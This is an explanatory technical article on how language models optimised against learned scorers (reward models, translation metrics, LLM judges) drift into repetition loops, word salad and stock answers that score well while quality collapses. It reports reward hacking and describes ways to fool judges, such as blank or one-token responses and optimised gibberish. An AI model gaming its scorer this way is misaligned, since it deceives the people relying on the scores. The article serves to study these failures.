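# Degenerate text from language models optimised against learned scorers

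## Generators, learned scorers and degenerate text

Engineers often train a language model to raise a score that a second model computes, because asking people to judge every output would cost far more. The score is meant to measure quality, but it sometimes keeps rising while the text turns into endless repetition, word salad or one stock answer. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained an English-to-German translation model to score well on BLEURT, a neural network that grades a translation by comparing it with a human one. The model produced the same garbled German hotel review for 689 of the 3,003 sentences in the test set, and the BLEURT score stayed high.

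The generator, called the "policy" in reinforcement learning, is the model that writes the text. It defines a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over output texts $y$ for an input $x$, where $\theta$ is the network's weights. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The learned scorer is the model that grades the text, and the grade is called the proxy score. Degenerate text is output that is repetitive, ungrammatical, incoherent, or the same for every input. A loop is a span that repeats until the model reaches its length limit.

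### Four kinds of learned scorer

A reward model scores a response to a prompt. Developers usually build one from preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected, by a person or by another AI model. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a judge preferring response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards. Training then minimises the pairwise logistic loss, given here as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it:

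$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the reward model and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the chosen response scores one point above the rejected one, $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point below, the loss is 1.31. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a reward of 4 is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses to that prompt. The reward model often starts as a copy of the generator, with an extra layer that outputs a single number.

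A ranker scores a document's relevance to a search query, and the search engine sorts its results by score. The ranker is trained on relevance judgements or clicks, often with the same pairwise loss, where a relevant document takes the place of the chosen response.

A learned translation metric scores a candidate translation against a human reference, the source sentence, or both. The older metric BLEU counts word sequences shared with the reference and has no learned part. BLEURT, COMET and UniTE each fine-tune a pre-trained language model to predict human ratings. BARTScore uses the probability that BART, a text-generating model, assigns to the translation, and needs no human ratings.

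The last kind is similarity between embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, $\cos(u,v) = u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Some embedding models also handle images, so the same formula can score a caption against a picture. Grammar and word order affect the score only to the extent that they change the vectors.

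### Ways of optimising against a scorer

The best-known method is reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the generator as it stood before this stage of training. With a reward model trained on human preferences, the procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

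The second term is the KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over texts that the trained generator produces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The generator samples a response, the reward model scores it, and the training code subtracts $\beta(\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the score. An algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) then makes responses with a high net reward more probable. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the generator close to the texts on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

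How much protection this gives depends on $\beta$. The objective has an exact optimum,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \,/\, Z(x)$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A one-point advantage in score therefore multiplies a response's odds against a rival by $e^{1/\beta}$: about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1, and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. The penalty slows the move towards an overrated text and leaves the overrating itself as it was.

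Yan and colleagues used minimum risk training, a procedure from machine translation. It minimises the expected loss

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{\hat{y} \in \mathcal{Y}(x)} P(\hat{y} \mid x; \theta)\,\Delta(\hat{y}, y)$$

where $y$ is now the reference translation, $\hat{y}$ a candidate, and $\Delta$ a loss that grows as the metric's score falls. Nobody can sum over every possible translation, so the researchers had the generator propose 12 candidates per sentence and summed over those. Training moves probability from the low-scoring candidates to the high-scoring ones. Any metric will serve, since the method never needs the metric's own gradient. Unlike the RLHF objective, this formula has no term that holds the generator near its starting point.

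Best-of-$n$ selection does not change the generator's weights. The generator samples $n$ responses, the scorer grades them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A larger $n$ means stronger selection. Lambert notes in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that PPO moves the output distribution much further in KL divergence than best-of-$n$ does.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues started from the exact optimum above and solved it for the reward:

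$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

They then put this expression into the pairwise logistic loss. $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels, and what remains is a loss on the generator alone. Let $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the ratio of a response's probability now to its probability under the reference model. The loss is then

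$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

If $\rho(y_w)$ is above 1, training has made the chosen response more likely. The ratio $\rho(y_l)$ measures the same change for the rejected response, and $\beta$ sets how strongly a given change in either ratio affects the loss. When training begins from the reference model, both ratios equal 1, the difference is zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Because it depends only on this relative change, it can fall even when both responses become less likely, provided the rejected one's probability drops by a larger factor. The loss has no explicit KL term; *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the constraint is implicit in the reference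 model.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the change is scaled by a weight, which is near its maximum when the generator ranks the pair in the wrong order and near zero once the order is right by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weight and found that the language model could degenerate.

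In the original DPO recipe, people label the pairs. DPO optimises against a learned scorer when the scorer labels them. The generator writes several responses to a prompt, and the one with the higher proxy score in each pair becomes the chosen response. Responses written by the model being trained are on-policy samples. Many developers instead reuse public collections of pairs written by people or other models.

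All of these methods can lead to overoptimisation, which is training past the point where quality stops rising with the proxy score. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An overoptimised generator earns higher proxy scores on new inputs too, but the score is an imperfect measure of quality.

### Loops that need no scorer

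Generators also produce degenerate text without being optimised against a learned scorer. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, continue 5,000 passages from the web for up to 200 tokens. Under greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, 73.66% of the continuations ended in a phrase repeated at least three times, compared with 0.28% for human text. Sampling from the model's full distribution removed the repetition but made the text incoherent. The researchers also noticed that a phrase became more probable each time it recurred.

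Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured that feedback. They took a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles, fed it sentences repeated up to 100 times in a row, and recorded each token's probability at each repetition. In "I love oranges. I love", for instance, the word "oranges" is more probable the second time because the context now contains an example to copy. After a single repetition, more than 90% of tokens became more probable. Their probabilities kept rising with further repetitions, then levelled off. Even strings of random tokens showed the effect, though sentences that were more probable to begin with climbed faster. Greedy decoding favours probable sentences, so it produces the ones most likely to start a loop. The model is unlikely to have learned this from human writing, since consecutive repeated sentences make up about 0.02%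 of its training corpus.

*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) models how likely a language model is to escape a repetition loop. If the chance of leaving the loop during any one repetition is a constant $e$, the chance of still being inside after $k$ repetitions is $(1-e)^k$. With $e = 0.1$, only about 0.5% of loops last 50 repetitions; with $e = 0.001$, about 95% do. Real loops last longer than this formula predicts because $e$ shrinks as the text repeats. The paper also tested recent open models at default settings. When prompted for ordinary prose, Qwen3-4B looped in 0% of generations and Llama-3.1-8B in 7%. For structured output, the rates were 21% and 16% respectively.

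Researchers disagree about why networks acquire this tendency. Some attribute it to repetition in the training text, and experiments that trained GPT-2 on more and less repetitive data support this. Others attribute it to copying circuits inside the trained network. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, tested 17 existing models by starting from two random tokens, repeatedly adding the most probable next token given only the last two, and counting how often the chain settled permanently on one token. Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m are close in size and were trained on the same corpus, but 43% of Pythia's chains settled this way, compared with 5% of GPT-Neo's, so something besides corpus and size must affect the result. However, the test uses no prompt, and as few as nine tokens of preceding text can change its result, so it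 does not overturn the training experiments.

### Why reasoning models loop

Looping became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but it returned with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. Temperature sets the randomness of decoding. At 0 decoding is greedy, and at 1 it samples from the model's learned distribution.

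A response counted as a loop if any 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive words or word pieces) appeared in it at least 20 times. The researchers used this strict rule to avoid counting harmless repetition. With a laxer rule of 10-grams appearing 10 times, the rate for the model QwQ-32B was 49% instead of 4%. When the researchers read responses that only the laxer rule had caught, nearly all the repetition was harmless, such as a formula that the working needed repeatedly.

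| Model | Responses that loop at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B (teacher of the OpenThinker3 models) | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (the same model after light reinforcement learning) | 45% |

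The OpenThinker3 rows provide most of the evidence. Those models are students, trained by distillation to imitate QwQ-32B's written reasoning. A student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher, but the smaller one loops more than seven times as often. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause. The results by difficulty support this, since OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. The Phi-4 models are an exception because they often found the answer and then kept repeating that they would now present it, so easy problems gave them more chances to loop. The light reinforcement learning made almost no difference.

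To study how a learning error becomes a loop, the researchers trained small networks to find a path through a star-shaped graph, where several branches lead out from a centre and one ends at the goal. At each point, the walks in the training data step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and return to the start with probability 0.3. If the network cannot distinguish the right branch from four others, training spreads the 0.7 evenly, giving each branch 0.14, while the easy step back keeps 0.3. Greedy decoding picks the most probable step, so it goes back, reaches the same choice, and goes back again. In general, if the easy step has probability $p$ and the network confuses the correct step with others in a group of $n$, the correct step gets $(1-p)/n$ while the easy step keeps $p$. The trained network reached the goal in 5.5% of greedy attempts, whereas picking a branch at random would have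 reached it in 20%.

Loops also appeared when no branch was hard to learn. In one variant, the example walks took branches at random, but the network gave some branches slightly more probability than others and tended to favour the same ones on later visits, with its top choice unchanged across 80% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding always takes the top choice, so it repeatedly followed the same wrong path, and only 44% of walks reached the goal. Sampling at any of the higher temperatures tested raised that to about 99%.

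Higher temperature works less well when the underlying error is large. In a version of the hard task whose example walks also tried wrong branches, the network at temperature 1 produced walks averaging 67.4 steps, against 24.6 for a perfect learner. Similarly, among real models, the OpenThinker3 students mostly stop looping at high temperature but still write much longer responses than their teacher, which is why Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap. Higher temperature also doesn't always stop the loops. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026), which had Qwen3-8B assess 200 stories, reports loops in 14.5% of cases under greedy decoding and 4.5% at temperature 1.

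The effect of model size is less settled than it looks in the table. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) assembled 700 problems meant to provoke loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and report no significant correlation between looping and model size or distillation. Their figures are mixed, however. Among the distilled Qwen models, the loop rate falls from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion, which agrees with Pipis and colleagues, while the Qwen3 models stay near 30% at every size. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) also finds fewer loops in the larger of two models, but both are distilled Qwen models. Greater size seems to reduce looping in some families, but there is no good evidence yet that it does so in all of them. Commercial models from 2025 did better but still looped. Claude Opus 4.1 in its thinking mode, for example,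 looped on about 5% of the problems, nearly always by repeating digits.

Duan and colleagues also examined the networks' internals to see why a loop persists. The models they examined give most of their attention to the very start of the context and to the most recent tokens. Once the recent tokens are all copies of one another, the model has little other information for predicting the next token.

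### Text that scores well and reads badly

The translator with its hotel review had a different problem. It learned its stock answer during optimisation because the answer scored well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a proxy gap, $\Delta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) - \tilde{r}(x,y)$, where $r^*$ is the quality people want and $\tilde{r}$ is the proxy score. Degenerate text of this sort has a large negative gap, and optimisation makes such text more common. The extreme case is a universal output, one text that a scorer rates highly for almost any input or reference.

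Looping text alone does not show whether the generator or the scorer caused it. Pipis and colleagues' student models looped after training only to imitate a teacher, without a learned scorer. A generator trained against a scorer that overrates repetition could produce the same text. The causes can also combine, because a generator that already loops occasionally will produce many samples for such a scorer to reward. To separate the causes, it helps to check whether the model looped before optimisation began and whether the scorer rates the loop above a sound answer to the same input.

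The answer matters because the two causes may need different remedies. Some methods work on the generator alone. Xu and colleagues trained their generator on artificially repeated sentences, with a loss that makes each further repetition less probable. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centric models, describes a short training stage just before reinforcement learning that uses each model's own loops as its signal. Such training can still leave the original difficulty in place, such as a fact the model lacks. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) found that small edits to a network removed most word-for-word loops, but on hard factual questions the larger models often kept correcting themselves until the budget ran out.

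None of these methods changes the scorer. If the scorer rates a loop or a stock sentence above a good answer, further optimisation will push the generator back towards that output unless the scorer is also corrected or something else in the training outweighs its error. Correcting the scorer won't fix a model that loops because it never learned the next step, unless that model is then trained further against the corrected score.

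## Why learned scorers overrate degenerate text

A scorer has to generalise from a limited number of human-judged texts to everything a generator might write, so some of its errors exist before any optimisation begins. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) traces such errors to three causes. Annotators may mislabel a whole group of examples in the same way. A feature unrelated to quality may happen to occur mostly in good examples. Or a certain kind of text may be missing from the data, so nothing in training determines its score.

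To study each cause separately, Pang and colleagues built a toy task from Sudoku, whose rules forbid repeating a number in any row, column or 3×3 box. They wrote each 9×9 grid as a sequence of 81 numbers, gave the generator the first 36 to 80 of them, and had it write the rest. The learned scorer was a small neural network that estimated the probability that the finished grid was valid. A simple program can check whether a grid is valid, so the researchers could always compare the score with the correct answer.

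### Systematic mislabelling

In the mislabelling experiment, the scorer's training data contained 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid. Of those labelled valid, 500 were actually invalid, and these were the only grids in the data that ended in 7. The scorer classified 99.3% of held-out test grids correctly, but when given 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7, it rated all of them valid. After reinforcement learning against this scorer, about 85% of the generator's grids ended in 7. The generator's grids scored above 0.8 on average, but fewer than 15% were valid. A generator that only imitated the examples labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

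The test accuracy could not have revealed the problem, because the test grids came from the same data. Only about one in 2,000 ended in 7, and that grid had the wrong label too, so the scorer's error counted as a correct answer.

Random labelling mistakes seem to do much less harm. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public set of preference pairs, after swapping the chosen and rejected labels in a random share of them. The average score margin between chosen and rejected responses halved when about 16% of pairs were swapped for a model with 86 million parameters, and about 33% for one with 2 billion. The tasks differ too much to compare these percentages with the 0.05% in the Sudoku data. Still, random mistakes should do less harm because they have no consistent direction, so they largely cancel out, whereas the scorer learns a rule from 500 mistakes that share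 a feature.

Swapping half the labels left them with no information, yet the correlation between the reward model's scores and response length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. A preference for length can also favour loops, because they are long.

### Features that accompany good labels

A scorer can also go wrong even when all its training labels are correct. In another Sudoku experiment, Pang and colleagues trained a scorer on 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 random invalid ones. In 99.9% of the invalid grids, the bottom row repeated a number, so checking that row alone could separate nearly all the examples. The scorer reached 99.9% accuracy on the test set. In the first 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning, the generator wrote 133,283 grids with no repeat in the bottom row. Of these, 92.8% were invalid because of errors elsewhere, yet the scorer gave the invalid ones an average score of 0.98.

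The researchers found the same fault in real translation data, where they had not planted it. Expert annotators had marked the errors in Chinese-to-English translations, and the researchers trained a scorer to predict whether each token lay in an error-free stretch. The annotators had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as free of error. During reinforcement learning, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters. The translation model's BLEU score was 23.1 before this training and did not exceed 21.0 in any run.

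In a run with a newly trained scorer, the favoured token was "conduct". It made up only 0.01% of the annotated tokens, but about 95% of its occurrences were error-free. The translator began inserting it everywhere. One sentence, about parents making a fuss on Facebook, ended with people who could "conduct attention". In another run, the favoured phrase was "in accordance with". Pang and colleagues suspect that banning particular words would only lead the generator to use others, perhaps less conspicuous ones. Keyword stuffing on web pages exploits a similar correlation, since pages relevant to a search usually contain its words.

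### Kinds of text missing from the data

In the last Sudoku experiment, all 400,000 training grids ended in 1. The scorer's test accuracy was 96.5%. It wrongly accepted 1 in 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 in 1,000 that ended in another digit. The generator trained against the scorer earned an average score above 0.8, although fewer than 10% of its grids were valid.

A natural example comes from summarisation, where a generator was trained to write summaries faithful to every article in a group. The scorer was a faithfulness classifier with 79% accuracy, and its training data contained no summary shorter than seven tokens. After reinforcement learning, more than 90% of the generator's summaries had at most two tokens. The classifier was arguably right to rate these as faithful, since a nearly empty summary contradicts nothing, but its training data included no such summaries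 marked as unacceptable.

Pang and colleagues also examined repetition in German-to-English translations scored by a compact version of BLEURT, using rep-3, the percentage of three-token sequences in a text that duplicate another in the same text. Of the 247,157 human-rated translations used to train BLEURT, only 58 had a rep-3 above 40%. Very long translations were also rare, so the researchers looked at source sentences of more than 180 tokens, where both gaps in the training data matter. In the first 45,000 training steps, translations with a rep-3 above 40% averaged 42.7 on BLEURT, and those below 20% averaged 42.3. BLEURT did not penalise repetition in these long translations, which grew more repetitive as their scores rose. A similar gap in training helps explain why CLIP, which scores captions against images, is largely insensitive to word order.

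The BLEURT comparison used different source sentences for the repetitive and non-repetitive translations, and these may not have been equally hard to translate. A cleaner test is to add repetition to a good text and score both versions.

### Scorers that favour repetition

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran this test on a range of scorers in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*. They took text written by people and appended 10, 20 or 30 copies of its last four tokens, so a passage ending "hard to miss." would continue "hard to miss. hard to miss." and so on. A sound scorer should give the altered text a lower score. In the table, the first two scorers have their signs reversed so that a higher number is always better.

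| Scorer and text | Original | 10 copies | 20 copies | 30 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity, Wikipedia passages | −21.81 | −15.48 | −10.70 | −8.08 |
| RoBERTa perplexity, Wikipedia passages | −2.64 | −2.24 | −2.02 | −1.87 |
| BARTScore trained on news summaries, translations | −2.17 | −1.89 | −1.72 | −1.65 |
| BARTScore also trained on paraphrases, translations | −1.87 | −1.96 | −1.86 | −1.84 |
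| BLEURT, translations | 0.716 | 0.666 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

With 30 copies, every scorer except BLEURT rated the damaged text above the original. BLEURT correctly rated the damaged text lower, but the penalty shrank as the number of copies grew.

The scorers that failed all use the probability that a language model assigns to the text. Perplexity, for example, is

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big)$$

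where $T$ is the number of tokens and $p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ is the probability of each token given those before it. A lower perplexity means that the text is easier to predict. As Holtzman and colleagues noticed and Xu and colleagues measured, a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs. Because the formula averages over tokens, a long run of nearly certain tokens outweighs the harder ones in the original.

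A rough calculation reproduces the measured effect. The Wikipedia passages were about 256 tokens long, and their perplexity of 21.81 corresponds to an average log-probability of −3.08 per token. Thirty copies of a four-token sequence add 120 tokens. If the model assigns each added token a probability of 0.9, or a log-probability of about −0.1, the average over all 376 tokens rises to −2.13. This corresponds to a perplexity of about 8.4, close to the 8.08 that He and colleagues found.

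Unlike GPT-2, RoBERTa predicts a hidden token from the text on both sides, but it also fails on repeated text because the neighbouring copies make the hidden token easy to predict. BARTScore can also run in the opposite direction, measuring how probable the reference is given the candidate text. The repetition is then part of the input, so its own probability no longer counts. On a set of news summaries, 30 copies changed this score only from −3.249 to −3.252 in the summary-trained version of BARTScore, which supports the explanation.

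Word salad can also score well because of the same weakness. Tianxing He and colleagues collected the ten most frequent four-token phrases in Wikipedia text and strung them together at random. GPT-2's reversed perplexity, for which higher is better, was −4.46 for these strings and −25.64 for real passages. The translation and summarisation scorers did not overrate the strings, probably because random phrases have little in common with the source or reference.

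One scorer, UniEval, even overrated a stock sentence. UniEval grades a summary by the probability that a language model answers "Yes" to questions such as whether the summary is coherent. He et al. submitted a text consisting only of the claim that it was a coherent, consistent and relevant summary. It scored 0.905 overall, against 0.864 for summaries written by people. The text contains nothing from any article, so the same output could be used for all of them.

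### Reward models outside their training range

Reward models for chatbots learn from pairs instead of individual ratings, which creates a gap of its own. Suppose that the network turns a prompt and response into a vector of features $h(x,y)$ and that its last layer computes the reward $w \cdot h(x,y)$ from a list of weights $w$. For one preference pair, the pairwise logistic loss changes with the weights according to

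$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L} = -\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big(h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. Any feature with the same value in both responses cancels out of the last bracket, and its weight receives no correction. If both responses in every pair are fluent, a feature that registers looping or broken grammar hardly ever differs between them. Its weight then stays close to where it happened to start. In a real network the features change during training as well, so the score of a loop depends on how the network extrapolates. A model that has learned to prefer 400 words to 200 has had no evidence that 4,000 words of repetition are worse.

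A learned scorer can be reliable on only a narrow range of text, even among ordinary responses. In *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, Kutalev and Markoff (2024) trained a reward model (which they call a preference model) on responses from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama, Mistral and other chatbots. They tested it on pairs of responses from the model they wanted to improve. It agreed with human assessors on 56% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

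Length explained much of the difficulty. In most categories of Kutalev and Markoff's preference data, assessors preferred the longer response in about two thirds to three quarters of pairs. They balanced the data so that assessors preferred the shorter response as often as the longer one, retrained, and tested separately on pairs in which assessors preferred the shorter response. The table gives the accuracy for five of their ten task types.

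| Task | Shorter response better, other chatbots' text | Shorter response better, target model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 0.780 | 0.618 |
| Closed questions | 0.824 | 0.567 |
| Chat | 0.691 | 0.444 |
| Translation | 0.781 | 0.365 |
| Summarisation | 0.594 | 0.337 |

On the target model's text, accuracy fell below 0.5 in seven of the ten task types and was 0.5 in another. In summarisation, the preference model chose the longer, worse response about two times in three. When the longer response was better, the model's accuracy was above chance on every task, ranging from 0.538 to 0.746. Balancing the data had helped the scorer learn something besides length about other chatbots' responses, but much of this did not transfer to the target model's text. None of these pairs was chosen for being degenerate, so a scorer can lose accuracy well before a generator starts producing degenerate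 text.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, give an upper bound of $C + L\,\Delta\mathcal{D}$ on the error of a fixed reward model, where $\Delta\mathcal{D}$ measures how far the generator's output has shifted and $C$ and $L$ are constants. This bound allows the error to grow with the shift but does not prove that it will.

### Tests since 2025

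The scorers He and colleagues tested were small by current standards, and larger, better-trained ones no longer have some of these faults. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the pairs in RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. Their 28 alterations included typos, deleted words and empty phrases such as "and true is true" repeated five times. In most cases they altered both responses in the same way, so the better one should still have scored higher. A conventionally trained reward model's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on chat and from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning.

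Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase. This reduced the drop in accuracy on altered chat pairs from 15.3 percentage points to 7.9, although accuracy on the unaltered pairs fell to 90.5%. The training also helped with alterations that were not used in it. However, both responses in a pair usually carry the same damage, so the test measures whether their ranking is stable, not whether a damaged response scores below a clean one.

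Empty answers were a serious problem for LLM judges, which are language models instructed to grade other models' answers. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, the correct answer and a response that contained only a blank space, a punctuation mark or an opening such as "Thought process:". The study used ten such responses on five sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and reasoning. The judge only had to decide whether the response matched the correct answer.

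| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst single case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus 20,000 labelled openings | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Claude 4 Sonnet did worst on a single blank space, which it accepted as the answer to 57.7% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. Larger judges were not consistently more reliable. In the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had few false acceptances and agreed well with GPT-4o, but the false acceptance rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote did not reliably help either, and on grade-school arithmetic it raised Qwen2.5-7B's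 false acceptance rate from 12.8% to 87.6%.

Removing the question from the judge's instructions worked much better, cutting the rate for Qwen2.5-72B on the same arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. A judge given the question may work out the answer itself and credit the response with it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, suggest a similar mechanism for questions about images. Their judge gave undeserved credit to responses with no final answer more often when it was given the image.

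The last two rows of the table show how much training helps. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, labelled them as wrong answers, and added them to an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. The retrained judge rejected nearly all the empty responses, including blanks and punctuation, which were not among the new examples. Its agreement with human graders was 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect, so it had not simply learned to reject everything. Most of the improvement came from the graded answers, which alone brought the average down from 12.6% to 1.1%. The labelled openings mainly removed the remaining bad cases.

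Yu and colleagues' own judge, which checks responses against a list of criteria, gave undeserved credit in 1.5% of cases when responses were irrelevant, 11.5% when they lacked a final answer, and 18.0% when they were designed to deceive it. They used a separate rule, rather than this judge, to catch loops, and gave zero reward to any response that looped or exceeded the length limit.

There is less evidence on how current scorers treat repetition, because none of these tests added repetition to only one of two responses. Training Qwen3-4B with a model's grades as rewards modestly raised a repetition score, calculated differently from rep-3, from 11.51 to 13.58. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which reports this indirect evidence, attributes such increases to judges that overlook repeated wording. A version of the training that compared responses in pairs and followed a curriculum lowered the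 score to 7.52.

Random nonsense no longer earns high scores from the best reward models. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested one that had ranked first on RewardBench 2. Strings of random tokens averaged −3.42, while GPT-5's answers averaged 17.48, and no random string beat the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. They then trained a language model to search for gibberish that the reward model would rate highly, using only its scores as feedback. The resulting strings, full of repeated fragments in several languages, averaged 43.78, and all 800 outscored GPT-5's answers.

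## How optimisation finds the text a scorer overrates

Overrating a text does no harm if the generator never writes it. But optimisation makes high-scoring texts more common, whether or not their scores are accurate. A short calculation gives the size of this effect for the KL-penalised objective used in RLHF.

### Tilting towards high scores

The optimal generator $\pi^*$, given earlier, multiplies each text's starting probability by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$ and divides by the constant $Z$ so that the results sum to one. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. To derive it, take the reward written in terms of $\pi^*$, as in the DPO derivation, and substitute it into the objective. The terms in $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, and for any one prompt what remains is

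$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}] \;=\; \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*]$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the generator $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Suppose a generator writes normal text with probability 0.999 and degenerate text with probability 0.001. Normal text has a score of 1 and a quality of 1, while degenerate text has a score of 3 and a quality of 0.

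| Penalty $\beta$ | Degenerate share | Mean score | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.7% | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 5.2% | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 95.7% | 2.91 | 0.04 |

At $\beta = 0.2$, the two-point advantage multiplies the odds of degenerate text by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which turns odds of 1 to 999 into 22 to 1. The mean score nearly triples while quality collapses. The change is abrupt, since degenerate text makes up only half of all output at a $\beta$ of about 0.29.

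A text that starts with a small probability $q$ makes up about half the output when its score advantage reaches about $\beta \log(1/q)$. Because this threshold grows only logarithmically with rarity, making the degenerate text a thousand times rarer raises the required advantage by just $6.9\beta$, or 1.4 points when $\beta$ is 0.2.

This is still ample protection against some gibberish. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for token strings that a reward model would score highly. The best string they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chatbot Llama 2. A generator that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats (units based on natural logarithms) from Llama 2 and raise its mean reward by less than 0.03. The protection against loops is probably weaker, because once a loop has begun, a generator assigns high probability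 to each further repetition.

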